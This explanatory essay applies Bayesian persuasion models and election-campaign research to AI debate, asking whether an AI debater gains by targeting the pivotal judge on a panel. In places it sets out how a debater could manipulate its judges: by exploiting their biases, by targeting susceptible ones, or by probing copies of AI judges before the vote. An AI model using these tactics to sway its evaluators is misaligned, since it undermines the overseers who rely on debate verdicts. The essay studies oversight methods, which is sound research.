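Other economists disagree about how much private messages help, mainly because they make different assumptions about the messages and the voters. Wang, a co-author of both papers, found in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers* (2015) that private messages leave the sender no better off and possibly worse off. Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to her assumption that the sender draws each voter's message independently, which prevents the sender from coordinating coalitions. By contrast, Heese and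 Lauermann prove in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Large Elections* (2019) that a sender with private messages can produce any result in a large election, in at least one equilibrium.

Their sender exploits the fact that a vote matters only in a tie. Most of the time the messages are informative and the election isn't close. Occasionally the sender gives nearly everyone the same confusing message, and the vote splits almost evenly. A voter who asks when her vote would matter concludes that it would be on one of those occasions, so she gives her message the meaning the sender has chosen for them. The sender doesn't need to know individual voters' preferences, and in a numerical example the method works with 17 voters. But it requires voters to reason carefully about ties, which few human judges are likely to do.

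If voters simply vote for what looks best to them, the sender may prefer to avoid close votes. *Persuading Strategic Voters* proves that, when a proposal doesn't need unanimous support, the sender's best plan consistent with such voting never makes any voter pivotal.

### When every judge reads the same transcript

Because a panel's judges all read the same transcript, every argument is a public message. The debater therefore cannot gain the 4.5 points from private messages or use Heese and Lauermann's method. It could regain some of this if experimenters let each judge question the debater separately. A passage that only one judge has the background to understand might also work like a private message until someone explained it to the others.

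Public persuasion is also harder to plan. In *Persuading Voters*, Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019) studied how hard it is to compute the sender's best strategy when a candidate needs a fixed number of votes. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for private messages, but show that for public messages, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible chance of winning. One public message has to suit a whole majority at once, whereas with private messages the sender can work out how far to persuade each voter and then combine the results into majorities. The hardness result describes the worst case for large problems, so a debater with three judges and a few relevant facts could still compare the possible coalitions.

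A single shared transcript still allows the kind of targeting in the clinic example, where the announcement was public. Whether a debater should use it depends on how the judges differ. If they differ only in how much proof they need that an answer is right, as in the public case of Chan and colleagues, the best target is the median judge. If they care about different things or object to different errors, the best target may be whichever majority the facts favour.

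In a debate about closing a factory, the debater's strategy should depend on how the three judges differ. If they all want to know whether the factory is unsafe and differ only in caution, the debater should write for the one in the middle. If one cares most about jobs, another about pollution and the third about public spending, a debater arguing for closure could appeal to the judges concerned with pollution and spending when the factory is dirty and subsidised, and to other pairs when the facts are different. Leaving out the judge who is hardest to satisfy would also free space for arguments aimed at the other two.

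### Targeting the other side's supporters

A coalition doesn't have to consist of judges who already lean towards the debater. Eldar and Hidir (2025), in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, find that a politician may do best to spend on voters who favour the opponent. In their model, an advertisement prompts voters to think about which side suits them, without arguing for either. This may leave them more or less attached to the side they started with. People vote only if they care enough about the result to make voting worth the trouble.

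In one example, a voter called Lucy leans towards politician A and has a 73% chance of turning out to vote for A. An advertisement will probably strengthen her preference a little, but it could instead weaken it by a larger amount. On balance, it lowers her chance of voting for A by about one percentage point. The same advertisement lowers the chance that Ryan, who leans equally far towards B, will vote for B. So A should advertise to Ryan but not to Lucy.

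Which voters a politician targets depends on how the burden of voting varies between people. If low burdens are more common than high ones, as Blais and colleagues estimated in 2019, doubt keeps more people at home than an equal amount of reassurance brings out, so each politician targets the other's supporters. If high burdens are more common, each targets their own. In between, a politician may target two separate groups, mild supporters and strong opponents.

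Judges on a panel normally have to vote, so a debater can't win by getting the other side's judges to abstain. Eldar and Hidir also consider compulsory voting, and part of their result still holds. More reflection can only lose votes among the politician's supporters and gain them among everyone else, so the politician should still target the opponent's side. But the best target is now the group on that side closest to the centre, whose members are the most likely to change their minds, and no longer the strong opponents.

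Eldar and Hidir's politicians mostly try to maximise their margin of votes. For a politician who cares only about winning, a voter's value as a target rises in proportion to the voter's chance of being pivotal, provided that narrow wins and narrow losses are equally likely without that voter. A debater who followed the compulsory-voting version would look for a judge who leans slightly against the debater and is likely to decide the verdict, which is close to the previous section's advice.

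Even the preference for targeting voters on the opponent's side may not carry over to debate. It arises because the advertisement can push a voter in either direction, whereas a debater argues for one answer. If its argument reliably pushes judges towards that answer, a judge with a leaning of 0.55 is as good a target as one with 0.45. The result applies better to risky moves, such as raising a new consideration without knowing how a judge will react. Such a move is worth trying on a judge who would otherwise vote against the debater, but not on one who would already vote for it.

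### How well the models fit a debate

In most of these models, the sender commits to an honest rule before learning the facts, but a debater usually knows the facts before it speaks, can leave out any of them, and may be able to lie. In the prosecutor example, a prosecutor who was free to misreport would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore the reports.

Coalition-building is less fragile in this respect, because the politician in the clinic example wins with any of the announcements and has no reason to make a false one. Alonso and Câmara also describe a substitute for commitment. The politician shows the facts to an endorser who favors the proposal more than the voters do but less than the politician does, and the endorser announces which coalition should approve. With the right endorser, the politician does as well as with commitment.

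The voters do have to trust how the politician chooses between true announcements. After "not *c*", A and B each need to put the chance that the site is in their own district at 47.6% or more. If B suspected that the politician made this announcement noticeably more often when the site was *a*, B would vote no and the majority would be lost.

A bigger problem is that the voters are perfectly rational and act on the smallest advantage. A and B are certain to approve the clinic for an expected gain of 0.05, but real judges are less predictable. If that gain made A and B each only 55% likely to approve, and C were 10% likely, the proposal would pass 35% of the time instead of always. Even with A and B at 80%, it would pass only 67% of the time, because losing either vote usually loses the verdict. Raising C to 80% as well would increase that to 90%. Unpredictable judges thus give a debater a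 reason to persuade more of them than a majority requires, which favours a general argument.

Judges may also respond to things the theory leaves out. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, which excludes the jargon and padding that swayed people in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Duboscq and de Gournay (2025), in *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion*, list economists' attempts to allow for listeners who depart from Bayes' rule, start from different beliefs or pay limited attention. A debater might be able to raise such a judge's average belief, which the prosecutor could not do. The 30- and 12-point gains from switching coalitions are therefore not forecasts for a real panel.

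To build these coalitions, the sender also has to know what each voter would gain or lose in every possible state, not just which way each one leans. In *bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about applying the theory to persuasive AI, one participant expects that even listing the possible states would be practically impossible in most cases. A debater could manage with less, such as knowing that one judge cares about jobs and another about pollution, but it would then have to guess which majority was easiest to persuade.

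Finally, the politician in these models speaks unopposed, like the AI in consultancy. If an opponent could prove which district would get the clinic, two of the three voters would reject the proposal.

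## The case that targeting gains little: evidence from election campaigns

Both the pivotal-judge calculation and the coalition models assume that a persuader can change votes, and can change more of them by choosing the right listeners. Political scientists have tested these assumptions on real voters, mostly in the United States, and many now doubt them. Campaign messages seem to change very few votes, which leaves little to gain from targeting. Different kinds of people also seem to respond to the same message by similar amounts, so even when a message works, choosing who hears it would make little difference.

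Small effects and similar responses limit targeting in different ways. If every argument were half as strong, the break-even factor for a targeted argument (1.44 on the panel with leanings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1) would stay the same, but fewer percentage points would be at stake. If people respond alike, that factor is hard to reach, because an argument written for the middle judge would work no better on her than one written for everybody.

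### What campaign contact achieves on average

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine studies of their own. Most of the earlier studies randomly chose which voters a campaign would contact by post, phone, advertisement or home visit, and compared their choice of candidate with that of voters it didn't contact. For contact in the last two months before a general election, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one changed vote for every 800 people contacted. Kalla and Broockman think the earlier studies could support a rate of at most one in 175.

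The earlier experiments on personal contact were too small to settle much, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, a door-to-door canvassing organisation. It enrolled voters in online surveys on many subjects, sent canvassers to their doors with either a political message or a placebo, and later resurveyed those who had answered the door. The canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most to them and then described the candidates' records on it, so the conversations were already partly tailored. In the randomised experiments measured in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was about a quarter of a point in the wrong direction, with a standard error of one point. Pooling all the late experiments on personal contact, old and new, gave an average effect of 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66).

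Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised field experiment with more than 1.1 million advertisement views and found that online advertising also had only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote in each precinct.

Kalla and Broockman think they got these results because, by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard the arguments they care about and have settled on their party's candidate. Another common explanation is that rival campaigns cancel each other out. They point out that this can't explain their results, at least in its simple form, because an opponent who doesn't know which voters are in the experiment can't reply only to those the campaign contacted.

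The timing of the effects supports this explanation. In late August 2016, Working America's conversations raised support for Ohio's Democratic Senate candidate by 5.9 points. The effect had vanished when the researchers surveyed the same voters nearer the election, and the same kind of conversation had no effect in the closing weeks. Across the earlier studies, contact more than two months before a general election had an average immediate effect of 2.1 points (−0.2 to 4.5).

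A debate panel normally votes straight after reading the transcript, so persuasion has little time to fade. The immediate effects of early campaign contact are therefore a fairer comparison than the near-zero effects on election day, but even the immediate effects are small.

### Do different people respond alike?

A small average effect could hide large differences, with some people moving a long way and others not at all, or even in the opposite direction. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) designed the study in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* to look for such differences. In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they randomly assigned 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch either current presidential campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. In total, they tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people, in 59 experiments with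 the same design.

On average, an advertisement changed voting intentions by 0.7 points, with a standard error as large as the effect. It moved ratings of the candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant change. The researchers found no large differences between attacks and positive advertisements, between candidates and outside groups as sponsors, or between closely fought and safe states. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts. The researchers advise campaigns to think carefully before paying to target or tailor their advertisements.

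Coppock argues more broadly that groups that start on opposite sides of a question shift in the same direction, and by about the same amount, when they receive the same message.

If judges behave this way, the middle judge matters less than in the earlier calculation, which was based on equal pushes in log-odds. An equal push in log-odds moves a judge at 0.5 nearly three times as many percentage points as a judge at 0.9. If all three judges on the 0.9/0.5/0.1 panel instead move by the same number of points, they differ only in pivot probability, which is 0.82 for the middle judge and 0.5 for each of the others. The middle judge's share of the total gain then falls from 69% to 45%, and the break-even factor rises from 1.44 to 2.2.

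However, the evidence that different voters respond similarly is weaker than the evidence that they respond little. In one analysis by Coppock and colleagues, the effect on independents' voting intentions was 0.9 points larger than the effect on Republicans', with a standard error of 2.0. The true difference could therefore be nearly five points, several times the average effect. They also estimate that true effects varied between experiments with a standard deviation of two points, which is small in an election but almost three times the average effect.

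Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran four formal tests of whether effects were uniform. One, on candidate ratings across subgroups, clearly rejected uniformity (p = 0.0002). The other three gave p-values between 0.07 and 0.10, which is weak evidence of differences rather than good evidence of uniformity. The original article reported one of these as 0.96, which would have been much more consistent with uniform effects, but *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* corrects it to 0.0961.

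One of the differences involves party loyalty. Advertisements on the Democratic side improved Democrats' ratings by 0.11 on the five-point scale, while those on the Republican side had no detectable effect on Democrats' ratings. Republicans responded about equally to both. So even in this study, opposed groups did not always respond alike, although the exceptions were small in absolute terms.

### Choosing a better message for everyone

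Some messages also persuade more than others, and a campaign can use the better ones without knowing anything about individual voters. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The experiments were one company's complete archive, so campaigns could not withhold their failures or their successes.

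In the 2018 races, the average advertisement changed voting intentions by 2.3 points, and the advertisements' true effects had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. (The 1.4 is from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*; the article's text gives 1.5.) The average and standard deviation were 1.2 and 0.5 points in 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 and 0.3 points in the 2020 presidential race. So an advertisement could easily be 50% more or less persuasive than the average.

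Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants rate the advertisements for features such as tone, emotion, use of facts and type of speaker. Features that predicted success in one election usually failed to do so in another, and campaigns would have learned little from the theories of academics or consultants. The researchers calculate that a typical Senate campaign should spend 10 to 13% of its media budget on producing and testing advertisements, because testing identifies effective advertisements that theory can't predict.

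This variation raises the standard a targeted argument has to meet. If effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation half the average, the best of ten advertisements will be about 1.8 times as persuasive as the average one. A debater that could test ten arguments on people like its judges would therefore have a much stronger general argument without knowing anything about the individual judges. It could test targeted arguments the same way, but it would need test subjects who resembled the middle judge.

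From the archive, the researchers also estimate that an advertisement in the 2020 races below the presidency had about 100 times as much effect when seen in a survey as when seen in ordinary life. Debate judges are more like the survey respondents, since they have agreed to consider the material and they answer immediately afterwards. The survey effects of one or two points are therefore more relevant to debate than the hundredths of a point that a single advertisement produces in ordinary life.

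### Are voters in the middle easier to move?

Campaigns often equate swing voters with independents, who don't identify with either party. Kalla and Broockman looked separately at independents in their canvassing studies and found no consistent effect on them either. Hewitt and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found some evidence that independents moved somewhat further than partisans. These findings and the imprecise result from Coppock and colleagues are consistent with a modest advantage from targeting the middle, but they don't establish one.

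Calling oneself an independent is also a poor measure of whether a voter's leaning is near one half. Kalla and Broockman note that almost all independents have a party to guide them. A voter who calls herself independent but votes Republican nine times out of ten has a leaning of 0.9, and counting her as a swing voter would hide any special responsiveness among people who are really undecided. None of these comparisons directly tests whether a judge at 0.5 is easier to move than one at 0.9.

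Polls may also make swing voters look more common than they are. Kalla and Broockman, citing Gelman and colleagues' work on the "mythical swing voter" (2016), raise the possibility that many apparent effects of campaign events come from changes in who answers surveys. If a candidate has a bad week, disheartened supporters may ignore pollsters, and the candidate's rating falls even though hardly anyone has changed their mind. Debate researchers can avoid this problem by recording the same judges' votes before and after a debate.

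Jacobs-Harukawa's *Does Microtargeting Work?* found a more encouraging result for targeting during the 2020 presidential election. Among unaligned voters who had not yet voted, showing people a matched advertisement against Joe Biden, instead of a random one from the same set of five, lowered the intention to vote for him by 7.1 points. The effect on partisans was negligible. But the unaligned group had only 586 people, and the result was no longer significant at the 5% level in a different type of regression. Also, people who joined the study early formed the comparison group, while those who joined later saw the matched advertisements. The study suggests that unaligned people may be unusually responsive to a well-chosen message, but it doesn't show how far any single message would move them.

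Another approach is to target cross-pressured voters, whose opinions on some issues conflict with their party loyalty. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman 2023) describes a study by Endres of voters who agreed with the Republican candidate Mitt Romney on some policy in 2012. Democrats and independents who received a message about the shared position became more likely to support Romney or not to vote. Kalla and Broockman accept that cross-pressured voters can be persuadable but think there are fewer of them than there used to be, because Americans' views on issues increasingly match their party's.

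This research suggests a different target from the judge in the middle. In the debate about closing a factory, one judge might lean strongly towards keeping it open but also worry about pollution, while another is undecided because the issue bores him. A debater arguing for closure might find it easier to shift the first judge's view. Whether that judge is the better target would still depend on her pivot probability and how far her leaning is from one half.

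### Campaigns that found persuadable voters

Kalla and Broockman describe three cases in which campaigns did seem to change votes close to a general election. All three involved unusual efforts to find the right voters and a candidate with an unusual weakness.

In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its view. Many of them didn't realise that the sitting Republican senator often voted against abortion rights. The group sent letters only to the voters it had identified, which reduced support for him by an estimated 3.9 points (1.2 to 6.6). Using the survey to choose recipients also kept the letters away from abortion opponents, who might have responded by supporting him more strongly.

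In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left leaflets attacking the Republican governor over a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. An early experiment indicated that the leaflets won over black voters but put off white voters. The organisation had not expected this, and it removed many white voters from its lists. Its later measurements showed the same pattern, but the new list made an overall gain more likely.

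The third case was the 2016 presidential race in Ohio. Working America's first experiment there found no average effect, but the organisation used the results to identify the voters who seemed most persuadable. Focusing on them produced an estimated effect of 2.75 points (0.3 to 5.2). *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), a briefing for campaigns, estimates that such targeting in one state gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition.

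These cases are the best evidence in the campaign literature that people differ enough for targeting to be worthwhile. In North Carolina the two groups moved in opposite directions, so a message sent to everyone would have lost much of its effect. But Kalla and Broockman warn that all three results could be flukes, since dozens of other experiments found no effect. The Ohio estimate and the later North Carolina ones also need stronger assumptions than a randomised experiment, because they compare changes over time between voters whom canvassers reached and voters whom they didn't.

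The campaigns could also try a message on thousands of voters, see who responded, and then contact similar people. Debaters usually lack this advantage. A debater facing five judges for the first time can't experiment on them, though if it had argued before many similar panels, it might have learned which kinds of judges responded to which arguments.

### When targeting costs votes

Targeting the wrong people can lose support as well as waste effort. In *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded*, part of Kalla and Broockman's collection, Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers studied attempts to persuade voters by mail, phone and canvassing. They estimated that canvassing lost 9.4 points, and the study became a well-known warning that contact can backfire. But that estimate's confidence interval ran from −19.8 to 1.0, so the data don't rule out a small benefit. They estimated a gain of 7.5 points from phone calls,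 with an even wider interval, and an effect close to zero from mail.

An earlier experiment by Arceneaux and Kolodny estimated a still larger negative effect of canvassing, 30 points, but its interval also just included zero. The eight earlier experiments on personal contact near a general election found an average loss of two points, with a standard error of 1.7. Kalla and Broockman's larger studies then found an effect close to zero. Contact may sometimes repel chosen voters, but these experiments don't show that it usually does.

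The evidence is better for a backlash among people who see a message meant for someone else. Druckman reports that Hersh and Schaffner found little benefit from appeals to groups such as Latinos or born-again Christians, but a significant loss of support among people outside the group. Flores and Coppock compared Spanish and English versions of the same political advertisements. The Spanish versions increased support among bilingual viewers and reduced it among those who spoke only English.

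A campaign can limit this damage by sending each advertisement only to its intended audience, but a debater can't, because every judge reads the same transcript. This kind of backlash raised the break-even factor to 1.88 in the earlier calculation. The risk is greatest when an argument openly appeals to one judge's identity. An argument about a fact that matters most to that judge is less likely to annoy the others.

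### Would judges respond like voters?

The obvious reply to the sceptics is that judges in an AI debate are in a very different position from voters. Most voters have a party, have heard about the candidates for months, and pay little attention to any one message. A judge may be reading closely about a question she has never considered, with no party line to follow.

Inattention explains less of the small effect of campaign messages than one might expect. Working America's canvassers spoke to voters face to face and still changed almost no votes near the general election. In the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, campaign advertisements barely affected people's choices, even though 91 to 96% of those who saw an advertisement could report having seen one, according to the corrected figures.

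Party loyalty and prior knowledge are more promising explanations. Broockman and Kalla distinguish between them in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* Voters may learn something new but stick with their party anyway, or the message may add little to what they already know. Either explanation predicts larger effects on a judge who has no side and knows little about the subject.

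Ballot measures and primary elections offer a partial test, because voters can't just follow their party when they are deciding on a policy or choosing among candidates from the same party. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0) in ballot-measure campaigns and 4.5 points in primaries, though with a much wider interval (−1.4 to 10.4). Working America's canvassers, who had so little success in the general election, raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor.

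In a randomised experiment in North Carolina, canvassers left the same voters literature about both the governor's race, in which the candidates had party labels, and a state Supreme Court race, in which they didn't. The effect was equivalent to about nine points in the court race and 3.5 points in the governor's race. The difference fits the explanation based on party labels, but it could also be due to chance or to other differences between the races.

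The evidence is mixed. Coppock and colleagues also tested advertisements during the 2016 primaries, and found that they affected candidate ratings slightly less than general election advertisements did, although the difference wasn't significant. Ballot measures are a better guide to some debates than others. Judges deciding whether to make a vaccine compulsory may already know which answer their party prefers, but judges of an obscure scientific claim probably don't.

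The table applies effects of these sizes to the 0.9/0.5/0.1 panel. Each average effect is taken as the change in a judge who starts at 0.5, then converted into a push. The table compares a general argument, which gives all three judges this push, with a targeted one, which gives the middle judge twice the push and the other two none.

| Setting | Average change in votes (points) | Gain in verdict probability from the general argument (points) | Extra gain from the targeted argument (points) |
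|---|---|---|---|
| General elections, last two months | 0.1 | 0.2 | Less than 0.1 |
| Presidential advertisements, 2016 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Campaigns' own advertisement tests, 2018 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Ballot measures | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Primaries | 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| AI debates with one side rewritten | 8.6 | 10.2 | 3.6 |
| Philadelphia primary | 11 | 12.9 | 4.3 |

Because most voters lean more strongly to one side than a judge at 0.5, these figures probably understate the strength of the campaign messages. The row for AI debates uses the shift that Liu and colleagues measured after rewriting speeches to exploit judges' biases. That shift is larger than the averages for ballot measures and primaries, which supports the view that debate judges are easier to move than voters in a general election.

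Larger effects make targeting worth more only if the targeted argument is twice as strong on the middle judge. The results from ballot measures and primaries are averages over all the voters contacted, so they show that a general message works better when party labels are absent. They don't show that undecided voters respond more than others, or that a message written for them would work better on them than the best general one. If the general argument instead moved every judge by the same number of percentage points, the targeted argument would have to be 2.2 times as strong on the middle judge to break even, so one that was twice as strong would do slightly worse.

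## Can a debater tell which judge is pivotal?

The gains in the last table are for a debater that knows which judge is in the middle. A debater that guesses wrong uses its few words on a judge whose vote is unlikely to change or unlikely to matter. The case for targeting therefore depends first on whether the debater can identify the middle judge.

### What a wrong guess costs

On the 0.9/0.5/0.1 panel, a general argument that pushed every judge by 0.35 gave the debater a 60.2% chance of winning. An argument that pushed only the middle judge, but twice as hard, raised that to 63.8%. If the debater aimed the targeted argument at the wrong judge, the chance was only 52.4% for the supporter or 54.1% for the opponent.

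The table shows the average result when the debater finds the middle judge only some of the time and otherwise picks one of the outer two at random. In the last column, the argument also moves each non-target judge by 0.35 in the wrong direction.

| How often the debater picks the middle judge | Chance of winning if the other judges don't react | Chance of winning if the argument puts them off |
|---|---|---|
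| Always | 63.8% | 60.5% |
| Nine times in ten | 62.7% | 58.9% |
| Seven times in ten | 60.6% | 55.7% |
| Half the time | 58.5% | 52.6% |
| One time in three (a random pick) | 56.8% | 49.9% |

If the other judges don't react to the targeted argument, the debater has to find the middle judge about two times in three to do as well as it would with the general argument, and it does 3.4 points worse if it picks at random. If the targeted argument puts the other judges off, a debater that always finds the middle judge does only 0.3 points better than with the general argument. A wrong guess then drives away the undecided judge and leaves the debater with a 44.7% chance of winning, lower than if it had persuaded nobody.

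A debater that knows how unsure it is can avoid most of these losses. Suppose it can identify the middle judge with certainty on half of all panels and has no idea on the rest. If it always targets someone, and the others don't react, it gains an average of 0.1 points over the general argument. If it targets only when it is certain and otherwise argues generally, it gains 1.8 points.

### What campaigns know about voters

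A campaign's information is best on which party a voter leans towards, worse on what she thinks about the issues, and worst on whether anything could change her mind.

Some American states publish each voter's party or race, and campaigns learn a good deal from these records. They learn less from consumer data and social networks, according to Hersh's *Voters Perceived in Social Networks and Consumer Files* (2015).

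Campaigns rely on statistical predictions of voters' opinions on issues. In *The Accuracy of Microtargeted Policy Positions* (2016), Endres checked predictions from the 2012 election against survey data and found that they were right between 36% and 82% of the time, depending on the issue and the state. They were most accurate in Florida, where voters register with a party and the state asks for their race. If the other judges didn't react, a debater that found the middle judge 82% of the time would gain 1.7 points over the general argument, while one that did so 36% of the time would lose about three points. The comparison is loose because predicting a voter's opinion on one issue is different from predicting which way a judge leans on a verdict.

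Campaigns know least about which voters are persuadable. In *Persuadable Voters in the Eyes of the Persuaders* (2015), another chapter of the same book, Hersh finds essentially nothing in public, commercial or party records that identifies them. Researchers who study persuadability look at people's political knowledge, their values and whether their opinions conflict, none of which appears in a voter file. In *Voters, Algorithms, and Persuasion* (2015), an interview in MIT Technology Review, Hersh says that party, age, gender and neighbourhood don't really predict persuadability either.

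Political campaigns struggle to learn whether their persuasion worked, partly because votes are secret. They can check public records to see whether someone voted, but not for whom. A debater that sees how each judge voted has better feedback.

Many campaigns seem to respond by putting less effort into persuasion. Hove, Hobolt and colleagues (2026) note in *Preaching to the choirs* that earlier, mostly American research suggests parties use online microtargeting to get their existing supporters to vote. A debater can't do the same, since the judges will all vote anyway.

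### Appeals that reach the wrong person

Hersh and Schaffner (2011), in *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, measured how people react to a promise meant for someone else. They described a fictional candidate for Congress to 2,500 Americans, who rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to vote for him. The candidate was either a Democrat or a Republican, and he promised to work hard for the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. The promise to the middle class served as the general appeal, since most Americans consider themselves middle class.

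The general appeal scored close to 50, and most of the narrow ones scored around 30. Among people outside the favoured group, a narrow appeal lowered the Republican candidate's rating by 22 to 30 points compared with the general one. Inside the group, it made no detectable difference, except that born-again Christians rated the Republican more than 20 points higher when he promised to work for religious conservatives. But only about 7% of the sample were Latino and 7% belonged to a union, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain in those groups.

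The published article, *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013), draws on several such experiments and concludes that the penalty from mistargeted voters is large enough to erase the gains. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note* reports that non-Latinos who saw the Latino appeal rated the candidate about 25 points lower than those who saw the general one. Hersh estimates that a quarter of the people whom campaigns target as Latino don't identify that way. On those figures, the appeal would have to gain just over eight points among the other three-quarters to break even, and the Latinos in the study rated the candidate about the same either way. (Hersh, who is married and Jewish, looked himself up in a campaign database and found an unmarried Protestant.)

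Messages about issues seem less risky. *Targeted Issue Messages and Voting Behavior* (Endres, 2020) used the contact records of Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. Endres found gains among Democrats who shared a position with Romney, but a message on the wrong issue had little effect. The campaign chose whom to contact, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, it fits the view that an appeal to a group's identity annoys outsiders more than an argument about an issue does.

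In the factory debate, the middle column of the table therefore applies when a judge who cares about jobs reads a paragraph on pollution. The last column applies when a debater praises environmentalists in the hope that the middle judge is one. The penalties in the survey may also be larger than those in a debate, because respondents knew almost nothing about the candidate except his party and his promise.

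### The median on a panel that stays the same

A debate panel resembles the US Supreme Court more than it resembles the millions of strangers a campaign deals with. The Court's nine justices sit together for years and publish their votes. Martin, Quinn and Epstein (2005), in *The Median Justice on the U.S. Supreme Court*, used those votes to estimate which justice was most likely the median in each term since 1937. When they wrote, the median was Sandra Day O'Connor. Edelman, in *The most dangerous justice rides into the sunset*, cautions that the choice of method may affect who appears to hold the power. Epstein and Jacobi (2008), in *Super Medians*, add that some median justices have been far more powerful than others.

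A single ranking of the justices from left to right fits their votes well. Lauderdale and Clark (2012), in *The Supreme Court's Many Median Justices*, studied 4,186 decisions between 1953 and 2006 in which at least one justice dissented. One fixed ranking put about 8.7% of votes on the wrong side. When they let the ranking change with the legal issue and over time, the figure fell to 7.0%. A forecaster would have higher error rates, because the researchers drew the line between the two sides of each case after seeing the votes.

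The improvement looks small, but the flexible ranking greatly changes who is in the middle. With the fixed ranking, O'Connor is the median throughout the 1990s and early 2000s, and Anthony Kennedy, whom many observers regarded as pivotal, never is. With the flexible ranking, every justice is the median in at least one case. O'Connor was especially likely to be in the middle on privacy and criminal procedure, and Kennedy on economic activity and federal taxation. Even Antonin Scalia, one of the more conservative justices, was the median in 25 cases, 15 of them about criminal procedure. In the late 1960s, Hugo Black was the most conservative justice on criminal procedure and civil rights but the third most liberal on everything else.

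A justice's reputation can therefore mislead an advocate. In the term that began in October 2009, when people commonly called the court the "Kennedy Court", Kennedy dissented in nearly a third of the 18 cases decided by five votes to four. In 2012, many commentators expected him to decide the challenge to President Obama's health-care law, but Chief Justice John Roberts cast the pivotal vote.

As Lauderdale and Clark point out, litigants who want to tailor their arguments need to know who is pivotal. An advocate who tracked the justices by area of law would have had a better idea of who that was than one who relied on a single ranking. But Lauderdale and Clark estimated only the justices' positions, not whether briefs written for Kennedy, or anyone else in the middle, won more cases.

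### How predictable individual judges are

Lower-court judges also have habits that an outsider can learn. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Each magistrate sits alone and decides whether to release a defendant on a personal bond or require cash bail. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each magistrate's rulings, using a short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as the defendant's age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five questions per case matched at least 85% of the rulings.

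That result makes the magistrates look more predictable than they are. The researchers first removed about 18% of the cases, which none of the best simple trees could explain. If a tree matches 85% of the remaining cases and none of the removed ones, it matches only about 70% of all cases. Before the removal, the best tree's accuracy ranged from 61% to 99%, depending on the magistrate.

Overall, the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so always guessing refusal would also have been right most of the time. On a measure that gives both kinds of ruling equal weight, constant guessing scores 50%, but the trees scored 93% for one magistrate, 82% for another and 75% for one of the hardest to model.

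The researchers read the records of 100 of the removed cases. Some contained clerical errors, some depended on charges in other counties, and in others the magistrate had responded to details missing from the data, such as how violent an assault was. A debater would raise such details, so a forecast based on a judge's past votes may fail in the debates where argument matters most.

The magistrates also differed widely from one another. In similar cases, a magistrate gave the same ruling 76% of the time, but two magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. For one pair, the trees predicted opposite rulings in 305 of 326 cases involving a defendant aged 24 or younger, an assault on a family member and at most one earlier warrant. A debater that had learned one magistrate's habits would know little about another's.

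A debater that can predict judges' votes mainly learns which judges not to target. If a few facts about the case are enough to forecast a judge's vote, her probability of voting for a given side is usually close to 0 or 1, so she isn't a swing judge. A judge the debater can't predict may be open to persuasion, or she may be responding to facts missing from its records, and the debater can't tell which from her past votes.

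### What a debater could learn about its judges

Suppose the three judges on a panel keep leanings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 over a run of similar questions, and the debater sees every vote. It could guess that the median judge is the one with the middle number of votes in its favour, breaking ties at random. This guess would be right 44% of the time after one debate, 72% after three, 85% after five and 96% after ten. Three debates would be enough to pass the two-in-three threshold from the start of this section.

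This is close to the best case. If the questions vary as much as the Supreme Court's do, the debater has to compare votes within each subject, and it may have few votes on each. It also needs to see individual votes, because it can't tell from the majority verdicts of the same three judges which of them voted for it. Judges with similar leanings would be harder to rank, but mistakes in ranking them would matter less.

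If judges ask questions during the debate, both debaters can learn something about them before the vote. A judge who asks twice what will happen to the factory's workers has shown that she cares about jobs, but she may not be undecided, since a judge who has made up her mind can ask the same question to test the other side. Her questions are therefore a better guide to what to say to her than to whether she is the right target.

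With AI judges, a debater might not have to wait for a record of verdicts to build up. If it could run copies of the models on the panel, it could show each one a draft argument ten times and count the votes. That would reveal how each judge leans on the current question, which verdicts on earlier questions can't do.

Training a debater on one pool of judges could have a similar effect, even without an explicit record. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot learned from ratings to recognise susceptible users. However, its background text contained hints about who they were, and real judges may reveal less. Hersh thinks campaigns can't find susceptible people.

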